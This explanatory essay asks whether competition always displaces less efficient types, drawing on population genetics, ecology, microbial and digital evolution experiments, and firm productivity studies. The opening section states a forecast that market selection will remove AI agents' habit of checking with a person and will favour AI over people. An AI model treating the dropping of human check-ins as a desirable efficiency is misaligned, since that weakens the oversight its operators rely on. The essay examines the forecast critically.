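# Does competition always displace less efficient AI agents? What markets and evolution show

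## What it takes for one type to crowd out the rest

Competitive displacement occurs when one type of organism, firm or machine multiplies faster than its rivals and reduces their share of a population to zero or close to it. Ecologists use the idea to explain why one species disappears after another arrives, and economists use it to explain why badly run firms close. It also supports a forecast about AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The forecast is that companies will copy and fund the agents that do the most work for the least money and drop the others. Only the most efficient agents would remain, and any habit that uses resources without adding output, such as stopping to check with a person, would disappear along with the agents that had it. Some writers go further, including the AI safety researcher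 Dan Hendrycks, who expects selection to favour AI over people.

The forecast runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- The more efficient type gains share.
- It goes on gaining until nothing else is left.
- What wins is what people value.

A cheaper product may take 60% of a market in five years and then stay at 60% for the next fifty. A type may also displace all the others and leave everybody worse off. Evidence that cheap agents are spreading therefore supports only the claim that they gain share. The alarming forecasts also depend on cheap agents displacing every other type, and the reassuring ones depend on the winners being worth having.

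### Selection, fitness and efficiency

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), the differences affect how many of each kind survive and reproduce (differential propagation), and offspring resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes. Lewontin pointed out that none of the conditions refers to genes, so cultural inheritance would also work. A "type" can therefore be any heritable or copyable variant, such as a gene, a firm's way of setting prices, a trading rule, a language model, or the standing instructions that a company writes for one.

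The conditions do not include scarcity either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, selection occurs even though neither takes anything from the other. The slower strain's share falls towards zero while its numbers keep rising. A type that is losing share dies out only where something limits the total number.

Fitness is the rate at which a type spreads in a given environment. Efficiency is useful output per unit of cost, and it depends on how someone chooses to measure output. The two often go together, but the three conditions don't require them to. A type's fitness can also change with its environment. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues used an enzyme to copy RNA molecules. With an inhibiting chemical in the mixture, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant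 took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

The fitter type can even be the less efficient one. Cells of the mould *Neurospora* sometimes hold a mixture of normal mitochondria (the parts that supply a cell with energy) and defective ones called "poky". The poky ones take over, apparently because they suppress the copying of the normal ones. In another mould, *Aspergillus*, a similar mutant also spreads within cells, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Both kinds therefore persist, because selection within cells favours the mutant while selection among whole organisms favours the normal kind.

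*How evolution opens the black box of market competition*, from Fresh Economic Thinking, describes a toy model of four firms with twenty workers each, who either cooperate or defect by exploiting their colleagues. In a firm with fifteen cooperators and five defectors, each defector earns 12.5 and each cooperator 7.5, so workers who copy their best-paid colleagues will defect. Yet that firm makes 175 in total, while a firm of only cooperators makes 200. If the worst firm closes and the best one takes over its place in the market, the number of cooperators rises from 50 to 65 out of 80. Whether cooperation spreads therefore depends on whether workers copy individuals or customers choose between firms. The numbers are invented, but the difference between competition within firms and competition between them does not depend on them.

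### How fast displacement goes

The simplest model of selection has two types. Type A grows at rate a and type B at rate b, and x is A's share of the population. The replicator equation is the rule that a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's average fitness:

dx/dt = x(a − average), where average = xa + (1 − x)b

Subtracting the average from a leaves (1 − x)(a − b). With s for the difference a − b, the equation becomes

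dx/dt = s x(1 − x)

A's share follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first, because there are few copies of A to multiply, and slowly again near the end, because few rivals are left to replace. As long as s is positive and constant, no mixture of the two types is stable, and A's share approaches 100% however small s is. The displacement forecast rests on this mathematical result, which is correct given its assumptions.

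Solving the equation shows that the odds, x/(1 − x), grow in proportion to e^(st). A rise in share from 1% to 99% multiplies the odds by 9,801, from 1/99 to 99. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the rise takes about 9.2/s years. That is roughly 184 years at an advantage of 5% a year and 18 years at 50%. At 5% a year, moving from 99% to 99.99% takes another 92 years, and under the equation the share never quite reaches 100%.

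Some advantages are very large. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which pollen carrying one version of a gene beats pollen carrying the other by 2.7 to 1. The losing version's frequency falls tenfold every 2.3 generations. He concludes that biologists should hardly ever find such a gene in nature unless selection at some other level preserves it.

s measures a difference in growth rates, not in price or quality. An agent that does a job at half the cost does not necessarily have an s of 50% a year, because s depends on how many buyers notice, how soon they can switch, and whether the agent's maker uses the money it makes to expand.

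### Luck among the first few copies

The equation treats shares as continuous quantities in an infinite population. Real types start with a few copies, and chance can eliminate those even when the type is better than its rivals. Biologists call these random changes in shares drift. Drift matters most in small populations, where it can take even an inferior type to 100%.

Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, recounts how Ronald Fisher, and after him J. B. S. Haldane, worked out the odds for a single new mutant. Suppose each carrier leaves 1 + s copies on average, and the actual number varies at random around that average (in a Poisson distribution). The mutant's lineage, meaning the mutant and all its descendants, dies out only if the lineage of every one of its immediate copies dies out. The probability q of extinction must therefore satisfy

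q = e^((1 + s)(q − 1))

A mutation with a small advantage s has a survival probability of about 2s. With a 10% advantage, it has roughly an 80% chance of vanishing, and in a third of cases it leaves no copy even in the next generation. A simulation study, *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, put a single favourable variant into a population of 250,000 and repeated the trial 200,000 times for each value of s. The survival rate was close to 2s when s was small and fell below it as s grew, as it must, since no probability can exceed one. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general version, 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, so a new mutation is less likely to survive when reproduction is more uneven.

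A better type may have to appear many times before it takes hold, and which of several better types does so is partly a matter of chance. Charlesworth gives the example of malaria, to which different human populations evolved resistance through different mutations. But drift matters only at the start. Fifty independent copies with a 5% advantage have a more than 99% chance of leaving at least one surviving lineage, so a product launched to thousands of customers at once has largely escaped this danger.

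### When being common is a handicap

A constant s is a strong assumption, because a type's fitness can depend on how common it is (frequency dependence). Suppose A's advantage is 5% a year when A is rare, shrinks steadily as A spreads, and becomes a 5% disadvantage when A is nearly universal. The two types then settle at equal shares. Selection restores those shares after a disturbance in either direction, so the types coexist.

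Tobacco pollen fails on any plant that carries the same version of a certain gene, so a rare version finds more partners than a common one. Lewontin notes that this always leads to equal frequencies for all the versions. Fisher found the same kind of effect in harmless species that resemble poisonous ones, whose disguise works less well as they become more common. According to Charlesworth, biologists at first thought of natural selection as a fitter form replacing a less fit one. Today they recognise many kinds of selection that maintain several forms, and they search genomes for traces of it.

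Frequency dependence can also favor common types. If types do badly while rare and well once common, one does displace the others, but the winner is whichever first becomes common enough to do well, and that may be the worse one.

Lewontin wrote that selection in which fitness depends on frequency is common "and may even be the rule". In the simplest case, he said, one gene will disappear without such selection. The replicator equation's result that one type crowds out the rest may therefore describe a minority of situations in nature.

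### Competitive exclusion and the plankton

Ecologists call complete displacement "competitive exclusion". In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause studied competition between species that live on the same food. As Simha and colleagues (2022) put his hypothesis, when two species need the same resources, the one better able to exploit them outcompetes the other. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, made the idea famous with the sentence "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He argued that if two populations do not interbreed, occupy the same ecological niche and live in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the slower one dies out. Hardin added that one will always be slightly faster, since no two things in the world are exactly equal.

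Hardin illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% a year and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to his holdings. Eventually the second depositor has everything. The confiscation doesn't change their shares, but it ruins the first depositor, because without it both would keep getting richer. Even a certain outcome can take a very long time, though. If the two start with equal savings, the replicator equation implies that the second depositor will need about 47,000 years to hold 99% of the money. That is reasonable for species, since Hardin was thinking of geological time, but it is too long for most forecasts about technology.

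In the experiments Hardin cites, Thomas Park kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied, and Park's team could not control the set-up closely enough to make it consistent. Under those conditions, a species' survival was not reliable evidence that it was superior.

Hardin also held that no observation could refute the principle. If two similar species go on living together, ecologists conclude that the species must differ in some way not yet noticed, and keep looking for the difference. He defended this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which nobody can test in isolation either. The defence is reasonable, but the principle is still of limited use for forecasting a new case, because it cannot establish beforehand that two competitors are "complete"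 ones.

The standard counterexample is the microscopic algae of lakes and seas. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how dozens of species could share a small volume of open water. The water has almost no structure to separate them, and they compete for the same few nutrients, which run very short in summer. One species should displace the rest, yet in one pond, remains of the same dominant algae occur together in sediment spanning centuries or millennia.

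Hutchinson accepted the principle as mathematically true and used it to find out which of its premises fails. His main answer compares how long one species would need to replace another under constant conditions with how long conditions stay constant. If replacement is much quicker, as in a laboratory, one species excludes the other. If the two times are about equal, as for algae that breed over days or weeks, the season changes and favors a different species before replacement is complete. If replacement is much slower than the seasons, as with birds and mammals, species compete across the whole cycle of conditions, and exclusion becomes possible again.

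Another of Hutchinson's explanations was that some generally efficient algae need vitamins that less efficient species produce in excess, so they depend on those species surviving. Predators that feed on one species and spare its rival can also allow both to survive. Hutchinson doubted that vitamins and predators alone could explain how tens of species coexist, so he put most weight on changing conditions.

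### Firms that behave as if they maximised profit

Nature and the market are not wholly separate precedents for displacement among AI agents, though people who forecast it often cite them as if they were. Simha and colleagues observe that Hardin justified his principle with conventional wisdom from economics, and Hardin suspected that it had originated there. He quoted the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who argued in 1883 that if two merchants sold identical goods, the one who cut his price would take all the business. Economists had themselves already borrowed from Darwin.

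Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) is the most careful of these borrowings from biology. Alchian argued that under uncertainty firms cannot know which choice will maximise profit, and that economists do not need the textbook assumption that firms make that choice. Firms try various things, those that make a profit survive, and those that make losses disappear. He asked readers to imagine thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned a route. Similarly, if wages rise, firms that happen to use less labour will have lower costs than their rivals and survive more often, so the average firm will come to use less labour even if no employer changes his workforce. Imitation of successful firms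 corresponds to heredity, and innovation, including imperfect imitation, corresponds to mutation.

Alchian claimed less for this process than later writers did. A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one. It has to beat only its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". Long survival doesn't prove merit either, because a firm that has lasted a century may just have been lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back level with the other player. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

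Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that economists could treat firms "as if" they maximised profit. A firm's behaviour might come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but if it happened to match what a rational maximiser would do, the firm would prosper and expand. If not, the firm would shrink unless outsiders kept funding it. Barnett and Levinthal (2017), in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, call this the extreme form of the selection argument, because Friedman inferred the best possible behaviour where Alchian had inferred only relatively good behaviour.

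Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that Friedman's conclusion requires firms to have routines, meaning settled ways of deciding that last from one year to the next. In Friedman's own example, a firm decides at random. If it happens to choose well this year, it makes money and grows, but next year it chooses at random again, so good decisions are no more common than before.

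It also requires that a firm's growth depend on its profit. If the owners of the best firm take the profits out and spend them, its routine spreads no further. Both points follow from Lewontin's conditions. In the first case heredity fails, and in the second differential propagation fails. Friedman assumes in his passage that both requirements are met. Winter later built a model of firms with routines with Richard Nelson, but Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, remarked that economists still often quoted Friedman's essay and knew Winter's critique much less well.

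Later research describes other ways the process can stall. Barnett and Levinthal describe models in which weaker strategies survive against stronger ones because they became established early. In other models, luck persists from year to year and is occasionally enormous, so the best results come mostly from luck and selection can work against the most skilled firms. Institutional protection may also keep large firms alive when equally weak small firms would fail.

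### The conditions for displacement

Together, the equation and the objections give six conditions for one type to crowd out the rest. Whether people will like the result is a separate question, and depends on how closely fitness follows the kind of efficiency they care about.

- **One shared resource.** Both types must live on the same limited food, customers or money. Where B has a supply that A cannot use, A's advantage does not reach it.
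- **A lasting advantage.** What counts is the sum of s over time. Twenty years at plus 5% followed by twenty at minus 5% put the shares back where they began.
- **Faithful copying.** If a fraction u of A's copies turns into B each year, B's share stops falling at u/s. With an advantage of 5% and a copying error of 1%, a fifth of the population remains B indefinitely.
- **No frequency dependence.** A's advantage must not shrink as A becomes common, and it must not depend on A being common already.
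- **Enough time.** The conditions have to hold for something like 9.2/s, counting from a share of 1%.
- **Nobody protecting the loser.** Whatever a subsidy, a law or a loyal customer adds to B's growth rate comes straight off s. Hardin thought that competitors who doubt they will win understand this very well. They form cartels, lobby for laws against price-cutting, or sell a slightly different product under patent, and workers do something similar through unions and minimum wages.

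## Bacteria, laying hens and self-copying programs

Bacteria breed fast enough for biologists to observe selection over tens of thousands of generations. The longest experiment of this kind began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. According to *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, the experimenters move 1% of each population to fresh medium every day. The medium contains a little glucose, and the bacteria grow until it runs out. Each population grows a hundredfold to regain its former size, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Each doubling is a generation, so the bacteria go through roughly 2,400 generations a year, and the total has passed 75,000.

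The experimenters also freeze samples every 500 generations. They can thaw the ancestor, mix it in equal parts with its descendants and see which has gained share after a day of growth. By this measure, fitness rose quickly for about 2,000 generations and more slowly after that. It was still rising at generation 50,000, with no visible upper limit.

Selection made the bacteria better at taking share from the ancestor in the same flask, but this higher fitness did not mean higher output. *The stagnation paradox* corrects the common misreading that the populations grew about 70% faster than the ancestor by generation 20,000. The paper that gave the 70% figure also reports that the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. The evolved cells are larger, so whether the bacteria became less efficient may depend on whether output is measured by number of cells or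 by total weight.

### Two lineages in one flask

In the bacterial population called Ara-2, two lineages separated at around generation 6,000 and both are still there, even though they share one flask and one sugar, glucose. Biologists call them L and S, after the large and small colonies they form on a plate. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023) reports that L grows faster on glucose, while S is better at surviving after the glucose has gone and at feeding on acetate, a waste product of fast growth on sugar. In a direct test reported in *Metabolic modelling in a dynamic evolutionary framework predicts adaptive diversification of bacteria*, medium in which L had grown for a day contained acetate, which was no longer detectable after S had grown in the same medium.

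Each day, both lineages first eat glucose, and L pulls ahead, releasing acetate as it grows. Once the glucose is gone, S catches up by eating the acetate. The next morning's 1% sample contains both lineages in the proportions they have reached by then.

Those proportions stay stable because S's gain in the second phase depends on how many L cells there are to feed it. Suppose L makes up 90% of the flask. Nine L cells are then producing acetate for every S cell, and S gains share. If L makes up only half, each S cell has the acetate from just one L cell. L's lead on glucose then outweighs what S recovers later, and L gains share. Somewhere between these points the two effects cancel. When Ascensao and colleagues mixed bacteria from generation 6,500, S made up between 15% and 21% of the flask at the balance point. In terms of the replicator equation, L's advantage s is positive when L is scarce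 and negative when L is very common, so neither lineage can eliminate the other.

Both lineages kept accumulating mutations and adapting after they reached this balance, so newer variants of L could replace older ones while S lived alongside them. A third strain that was good at both jobs might have displaced both L and S, but *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* notes that none did in more than 14,000 generations. It attributes the coexistence to trade-offs, in which bacteria that are better at one task are worse at another.

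Coexistence like that in Ara-2 was common. Ascensao and colleagues cite sequencing showing that nine of the twelve populations had split into two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* examined beneficial mutations from the early part of the experiment and found that their advantage usually changed with how common they were. This happened even though Lenski had deliberately kept the environment simple. A constant food supply does not seem to guarantee a constant s, because the competitors change what is in the flask.

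Coexistence can end. In another of Lenski's populations, some of the bacteria evolved the ability to eat citrate, a second ingredient of the medium. The bacteria that couldn't eat it survived beside them for more than 10,000 generations, partly by feeding on substances that the citrate eaters released, according to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*. Then they died out. In Lenski's experiment, 10,000 generations take about four years, so an observer who stopped after three years would have reported stable coexistence. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations*, which describes a similar experiment with yeast, questions how general stable coexistence is.

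### Three strains and a toxin

L and S coexist although the flask gives them no way to keep apart. Other combinations of bacteria need distance. Some *E. coli* produce a toxin called colicin, which kills ordinary *E. coli* but not the producers themselves. *Spatial structure*, a review of research on microbial communities, explains how this can lead to a loop like the game of rock, paper, scissors:

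- Producers kill sensitive cells.
- Sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, because resistance has a cost. The mutations that keep the toxin out also tend to hinder the uptake of food.
- Resistant cells outgrow producers, because they do without the expense of making the toxin.

In 2002 biologists at Stanford and Yale grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. They grew some of the mixtures in shaken flasks and others on plates of jelly. Each day they copied the plates by pressing the old plate onto velvet and then pressing a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which kept the strains in the same positions. For a third group, also grown on plates, they pressed the old plate down several times at different angles, which scrambled the positions.

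All three strains stayed abundant on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the sensitive cells and the producers fell below detectable levels, and only the resistant strain remained. The scrambled plates are the most important comparison because they had the same surface and food as the undisturbed ones and differed only in the mixing.

On an undisturbed plate, each strain forms patches. Producers kill the sensitive cells next to them and spread into the empty space. Resistant cells then invade the producers' patch, and sensitive cells invade the resistant one, so the patches keep moving and no strain ever covers the whole plate. In a flask, the producers' toxin reaches every sensitive cell. In the team's computer simulation of a mixed population, the producers eliminated the sensitive cells, and the resistant cells then outgrew the producers.

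The resistant strain won in the flasks even though the sensitive strain grew fastest. In tests of two strains at a time in liquid, the resistant strain doubled only about 59% as many times in a day as the sensitive strain. Without the producers, the sensitive strain would have beaten it. A forecast based on growth rates alone would have picked the sensitive strain, which disappeared within a week.

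The team stopped the experiment after only a week because sensitive cells had begun mutating into resistant ones in large numbers. In the simulation, coexistence also failed when producing the toxin or resisting it reduced fitness too much or too little. The experiment shows that local interaction can preserve a loop of this kind, but not that it always will.

### Choosing hens or choosing cages

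Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982, the geneticist William Muir started a line of White Leghorns to try to breed the problem away. He housed each family of hens, all with the same father, in a shared cage, and kept or rejected the whole family based on how its cage performed (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*).

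In the second generation, 68% of the hens died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8% did, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens caged alone, where no others could peck them. Annual egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, a speed that surprised Muir.

By Muir's figures, most of the extra eggs came from hens surviving longer, which depends heavily on who else is in the cage. The average hen's survival roughly doubled, from 169 days of the year to 348, while the share of days on which a living hen laid rose by less than a third, from 52% to 68%. Multiplying days survived by laying rate gives 88 eggs per hen at the start and 237 at the end, close to what Muir counted.

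Popular accounts say that Muir began by selecting individual hens. *Darwin's Visible Hand* (Wilson, Snower and colleagues, 2026) reports that he first bred from the best layer in each group, that these hens did well by bullying their cagemates, and that after several generations the hens were plucking and killing one another and laying far fewer eggs. Muir's 1996 paper instead compares hens chosen by cage with unselected hens. The comparison shows that choosing by cage works, but not how much worse choosing by hen would have been.

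*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment in which researchers bred two lines of Japanese quail for body weight while restricting their access to food. They selected birds in one line only for the effect of their genes on their own weight, and in the other also for the effect of their genes on the birds around them. After 23 rounds of selection, the first line was no heavier and its deaths had risen by about 0.32 per round, while the second had gained about 0.52 grams per round. The margins of error are wide, roughly half of each figure, but a later experiment on the same population confirmed the pattern.

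In the first quail line, selecting for weight did not make the birds heavier. Birds whose genes made them heavier also made their neighbours lighter, and the two effects cancelled out. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes the same failure in the plant *Arabidopsis*, where leaf area responded to selection among groups but not among individuals.

The unit of selection is whatever the breeder keeps or discards as a whole. A hen that bullies her cagemates ranks higher within her cage but lowers the cage's total egg production. The breeder wants eggs either way, but bullying spreads if the breeder picks the best hen from each cage and declines if the breeder picks the best cages. The toy model of four firms had the same structure, and a company faces the same choice when it decides whether to score AI agents individually or as a team.

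Muir's breeding scheme imposed conditions that rarely occur together in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups* lists what selection among groups needs to be effective: small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and failed groups that leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. Most biologists think this combination is too uncommon to explain much cooperation in the wild. A trait that benefits the group at its bearer's expense will not usually spread unless someone sets up the competition so that whole groups win or lose.

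### Parasites in computer memory

Unlike Muir, the biologist Thomas Ray built a system in which nobody decided what counted as success. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Ray placed in it one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. The system gave each program turns on the processor and introduced occasional errors. Once the memory was about 80% full, it also began deleting programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that had made the most mistakes.

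Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions. Ray traced how a single error could produce one. Each program calculated its own length by searching for a marker at its end. If one bit changed in the marker at the start of its copying code, the search stopped there, and the program calculated its length as 45 instructions. It copied only those 45, so its offspring had no copying code. Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another but let them run one another's code, so the offspring could use a neighbour's copying routine.

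The parasite had only 45 instructions to copy, so it multiplied faster than its host in a setting that favoured small programs. Its only direct harm to the host was competing for memory and processor time. But it could not reproduce without borrowing a routine from a host, and it could search only a few hundred instructions away for one. As parasites replaced hosts, more of them found no routine within reach, failed to copy themselves and accumulated errors, which moved them to the front of the queue for deletion. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle began again.

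Ray also tested how parasites affected the variety of hosts. He switched off mutation and started with host programs of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths survived, as expected if shorter programs copy faster. When he repeated the run with one parasite added, 16 lengths survived, counting the parasite. A type that exploits the others can thus keep some of them from taking over, much as predators may do among plankton.

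In longer runs, some hosts became immune to the parasites, and others evolved into what Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control, and the parasite's share of processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and dominated the memory. Later descendants could copy themselves only when a similar program was next to them, and even shorter programs then evolved that exploited this cooperation.

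### Plenty and scarcity in Avida

Avida is a later system of the same general kind. In its usual form, the program that copies itself fastest displaces the others, as *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains. In 2004, Chow, Wilke and colleagues changed one feature in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*. They supplied nine resources that could be used up, and a program obtained each one by performing a particular logical operation, so the reward for an operation fell as more programs performed it. The population stayed at 3,000, with no parasites and no separate regions that could serve as refuges.

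At intermediate supply rates, a single ancestor gave rise to several species, up to six in one run. When the team removed a species and reintroduced a few copies, it grew back to its former numbers. At very low rates, the rewards were too small to make up for the effort of any operation, and only one species remained.

At the highest rates, one species again took over. The population was fixed, so when resources became abundant, the programs competed for the 3,000 places instead. Using a neglected resource no longer helped much, because the popular ones never ran short, and the fastest copier won.

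### Which conditions failed

Bacteria follow the simple replicator equation when all its conditions hold. *Limitation by a shared mutualist promotes coexistence of multiple competing partners* reports growing two strains of *E. coli* on lactose with more amino acids than they needed. The slower strain lost share from all five starting mixtures, even when it made up just 0.6% of the cells, so being rare gave it no advantage.

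Ara-2 broke two linked conditions. L and S did not live on a single shared resource, and S's fitness depended on how common L was because L produced S's second food. Avida broke the same two conditions when resource supply was intermediate and met them again when resources were plentiful. Tierra's hosts and parasites competed for the same memory and processor time, but the parasite's advantage disappeared as it became common. On the undisturbed plates, the missing condition was a lasting advantage, because a patch that gained ground soon met a strain that could invade it. Muir's experiment met all six conditions. He discarded the losing families entirely, and because the competition was between cages, displacement favoured hens that could live together.

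## Productive and unproductive firms in the same industry

A firm closes when it runs out of money and nobody will lend it more, or when its owners give up. No one removes the weakest firms from an industry the way Muir removed his worst cages of hens. Whether competition displaces inefficient firms therefore depends on how closely a firm's access to money tracks its efficiency.

### Growth out of profits

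Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the standard account in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Firms in their theory follow routines and sometimes search for better ones. In the simplest version, firms expand using their own profits. A firm with a profitable routine builds a second factory and runs it the same way, so the routine spreads.

Suppose one firm earns 10% a year on its capital, another earns 6%, and both reinvest all their profits. The difference in their growth rates, s, is 4% a year, so the more profitable firm needs about 230 years to go from 1% of their combined capital to 99%. If its owners spend half its profits instead, its capital grows by only 5% a year, and the less profitable firm's share rises.

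Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that Nelson and Winter's result assumes fixed prices and equal access to technology. Firms then differ only in their decisions, and one way of deciding earns the most however much the other firms produce, which corresponds to the constant s in the replicator equation.

When a group of profitable firms expands, it lowers the price of what it sells and raises the price of what it buys, so its advantage can shrink as it grows. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models this feedback. If prices react strongly enough to output, profits and market shares can cycle indefinitely, and inefficient firms can then even drive out efficient ones. The model also specifies how reinvestment affects a firm's survival, which depends on its return on investment multiplied by its owner's patience.

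Chance also affects which firms survive. According to Blume and Easley, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, which a run of losses eventually exhausts. A firm that hoards cash serves its owners less well but is more likely to last.

### Twice the output from the same inputs

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that plants in the same US manufacturing industry differ widely in productivity. If competition quickly removed inefficient producers, they would be about equally productive. The paper measures total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of labour, capital and materials. On average across narrowly defined industries, the plant at the 90th percentile made 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. In industries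 where this gap was one standard deviation above average, the ratio was about 2.3.

These gaps persist but shrink over time. When economists predict a producer's productivity from its productivity a year earlier, they get coefficients of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, a lead halves in about two years. Suppose a firm has 10% of its industry and starts out growing 10% a year faster than the rest. If its growth advantage shrinks at that rate, its extra growth over all years adds up to only 33%, and its share levels off at about 13%. The calculation overstates the fading if some differences between firms are permanent, but it shows how a firm with a large lead can fail to displace its rivals.

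### Productive plants that lose money

Most business records list revenue rather than physical output, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) studied industries with separate data on quantities and prices. Prices tended to be lower at plants that made more from the same inputs, and higher at plants that earned more revenue from them.

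In a hypothetical industry, two plants each spend $100 on inputs. Plant A makes 120 units, but demand for them is weak, so they sell for 80 cents each and bring in $96. Plant B makes 90 units and sells them for $1.20 each, for a total of $108. A is a third more productive but loses money. Selection acts on profitability, which depends on both efficiency and demand. Foster and colleagues concluded that earlier studies had mixed up the two and so understated the effect of efficiency on survival.

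Hsieh and Klenow (2008) used the same distinction in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* to look for obstacles to selection. In their model, every plant sells a slightly different product. A more productive plant should attract more labour and capital, expand, and cut its price until a dollar of inputs brings in the same revenue there as anywhere else in the industry. If revenue per unit of input differs between plants, something is keeping some of them too small or others too large.

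In this model, less productive plants survive even when nothing interferes with competition. They are smaller, but they stay in business because some customers prefer their products. A gap in physical productivity therefore does not by itself show that selection has failed.

Hsieh and Klenow applied the model to government surveys covering about 40,000 Indian plants a year, 100,000 to 200,000 Chinese firms and more than 160,000 US plants. In the latest year of data for each country, revenue per unit of input at the 90th percentile was 5.0 times that at the 10th in India, 4.9 times in China and 3.3 times in the US. They estimated that spreading labour and capital as evenly as in the US would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. India also had many more plants with very low physical productivity, as one would expect if policy keeps inefficient plants open.

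The US ratio of 3.3 is well above Syverson's 1.92, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on how economists measure output and inputs. The US benchmark may also make the country look more efficient than it is. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the edited US census data that researchers normally use with the plants' original reports, and found much more variation in the originals. The US appeared to allocate resources about five times as efficiently in the edited data as in the raw data for 2002 and 2007, and 50 times as efficiently for 2012. Hsieh and Klenow used earlier years, but similar editing would make the US look better relative to countries with rougher records.

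### Measuring selection among firms

An industry's productivity is the average of its firms' productivities, weighted by their shares. Write pᵢ for firm i's productivity, sᵢ for its share, and p̄ and s̄ for the plain averages of each. Then

Σ sᵢpᵢ = p̄ + Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(pᵢ − p̄)

The last term, the covariance term, is positive when the more productive firms are also the larger ones. Suppose three firms have productivities of 1, 1.5 and 2 and shares of 20%, 30% and 50%. The weighted average is 1.65 and the plain average is 1.5. The difference of 0.15 is the covariance term, which comes from the more productive firms having larger shares.

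A larger covariance term does not always mean more displacement. If the worst of the three firms closes and the others keep their relative sizes, their shares become 37.5% and 62.5%. Industry productivity rises from 1.65 to about 1.81, but the covariance term falls from 0.15 to about 0.06 because the closure raises the plain average even more. If only the best firm remained, the term would be zero.

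The covariance term also describes a single point in time. To measure selection over time, economists split the yearly change in industry productivity into a part from firms improving (the within effect) and a part from shares moving between firms (the between effect). If the three firms' shares shift to 15%, 30% and 55% while their productivities stay the same, the industry gains 0.05, all from the between effect. The industry would gain the same amount if each firm improved by 0.05 and the shares didn't change, but the gain would then come entirely from the within effect.

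*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) splits productivity growth at 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007 into improvement within firms and shifts of jobs between them. Nearly all of the growth took place within firms. In the median industry, shifts between firms accounted for 10% of growth in France, 9% in the US, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany, where jobs moved slightly towards less productive firms.

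They then tested whether productive firms' sales grew faster. Productivity accounted for between 14% and 19% of the variation in sales growth in the median industry of each country. Almost all of that came from recent changes in productivity, while how productive a firm already was compared with its rivals explained close to nothing. The replicator equation, with productivity as fitness, predicts instead that a firm that stays ahead should keep gaining share. Even the link with recent changes may overstate the effect of selection, since a firm that wins a large order will often produce more per worker that year.

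An earlier study of French and Italian firms by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, found that more productive firms earned persistently higher profits. But neither productivity nor profit had much to do with how fast a firm grew. Winter had warned that selection needs growth to depend on profit. That link was weak or missing in these data, which suggests that selection stalls there.

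### What keeps weak firms open

Distance protects some less efficient firms from competition. A rival that makes a product 15% more cheaply can't undercut the local firm in a town where delivery adds 20% to the rival's price. Hsieh and Klenow treat high transport costs like a tax on a plant's output, because these costs keep a productive plant smaller than it would otherwise be.

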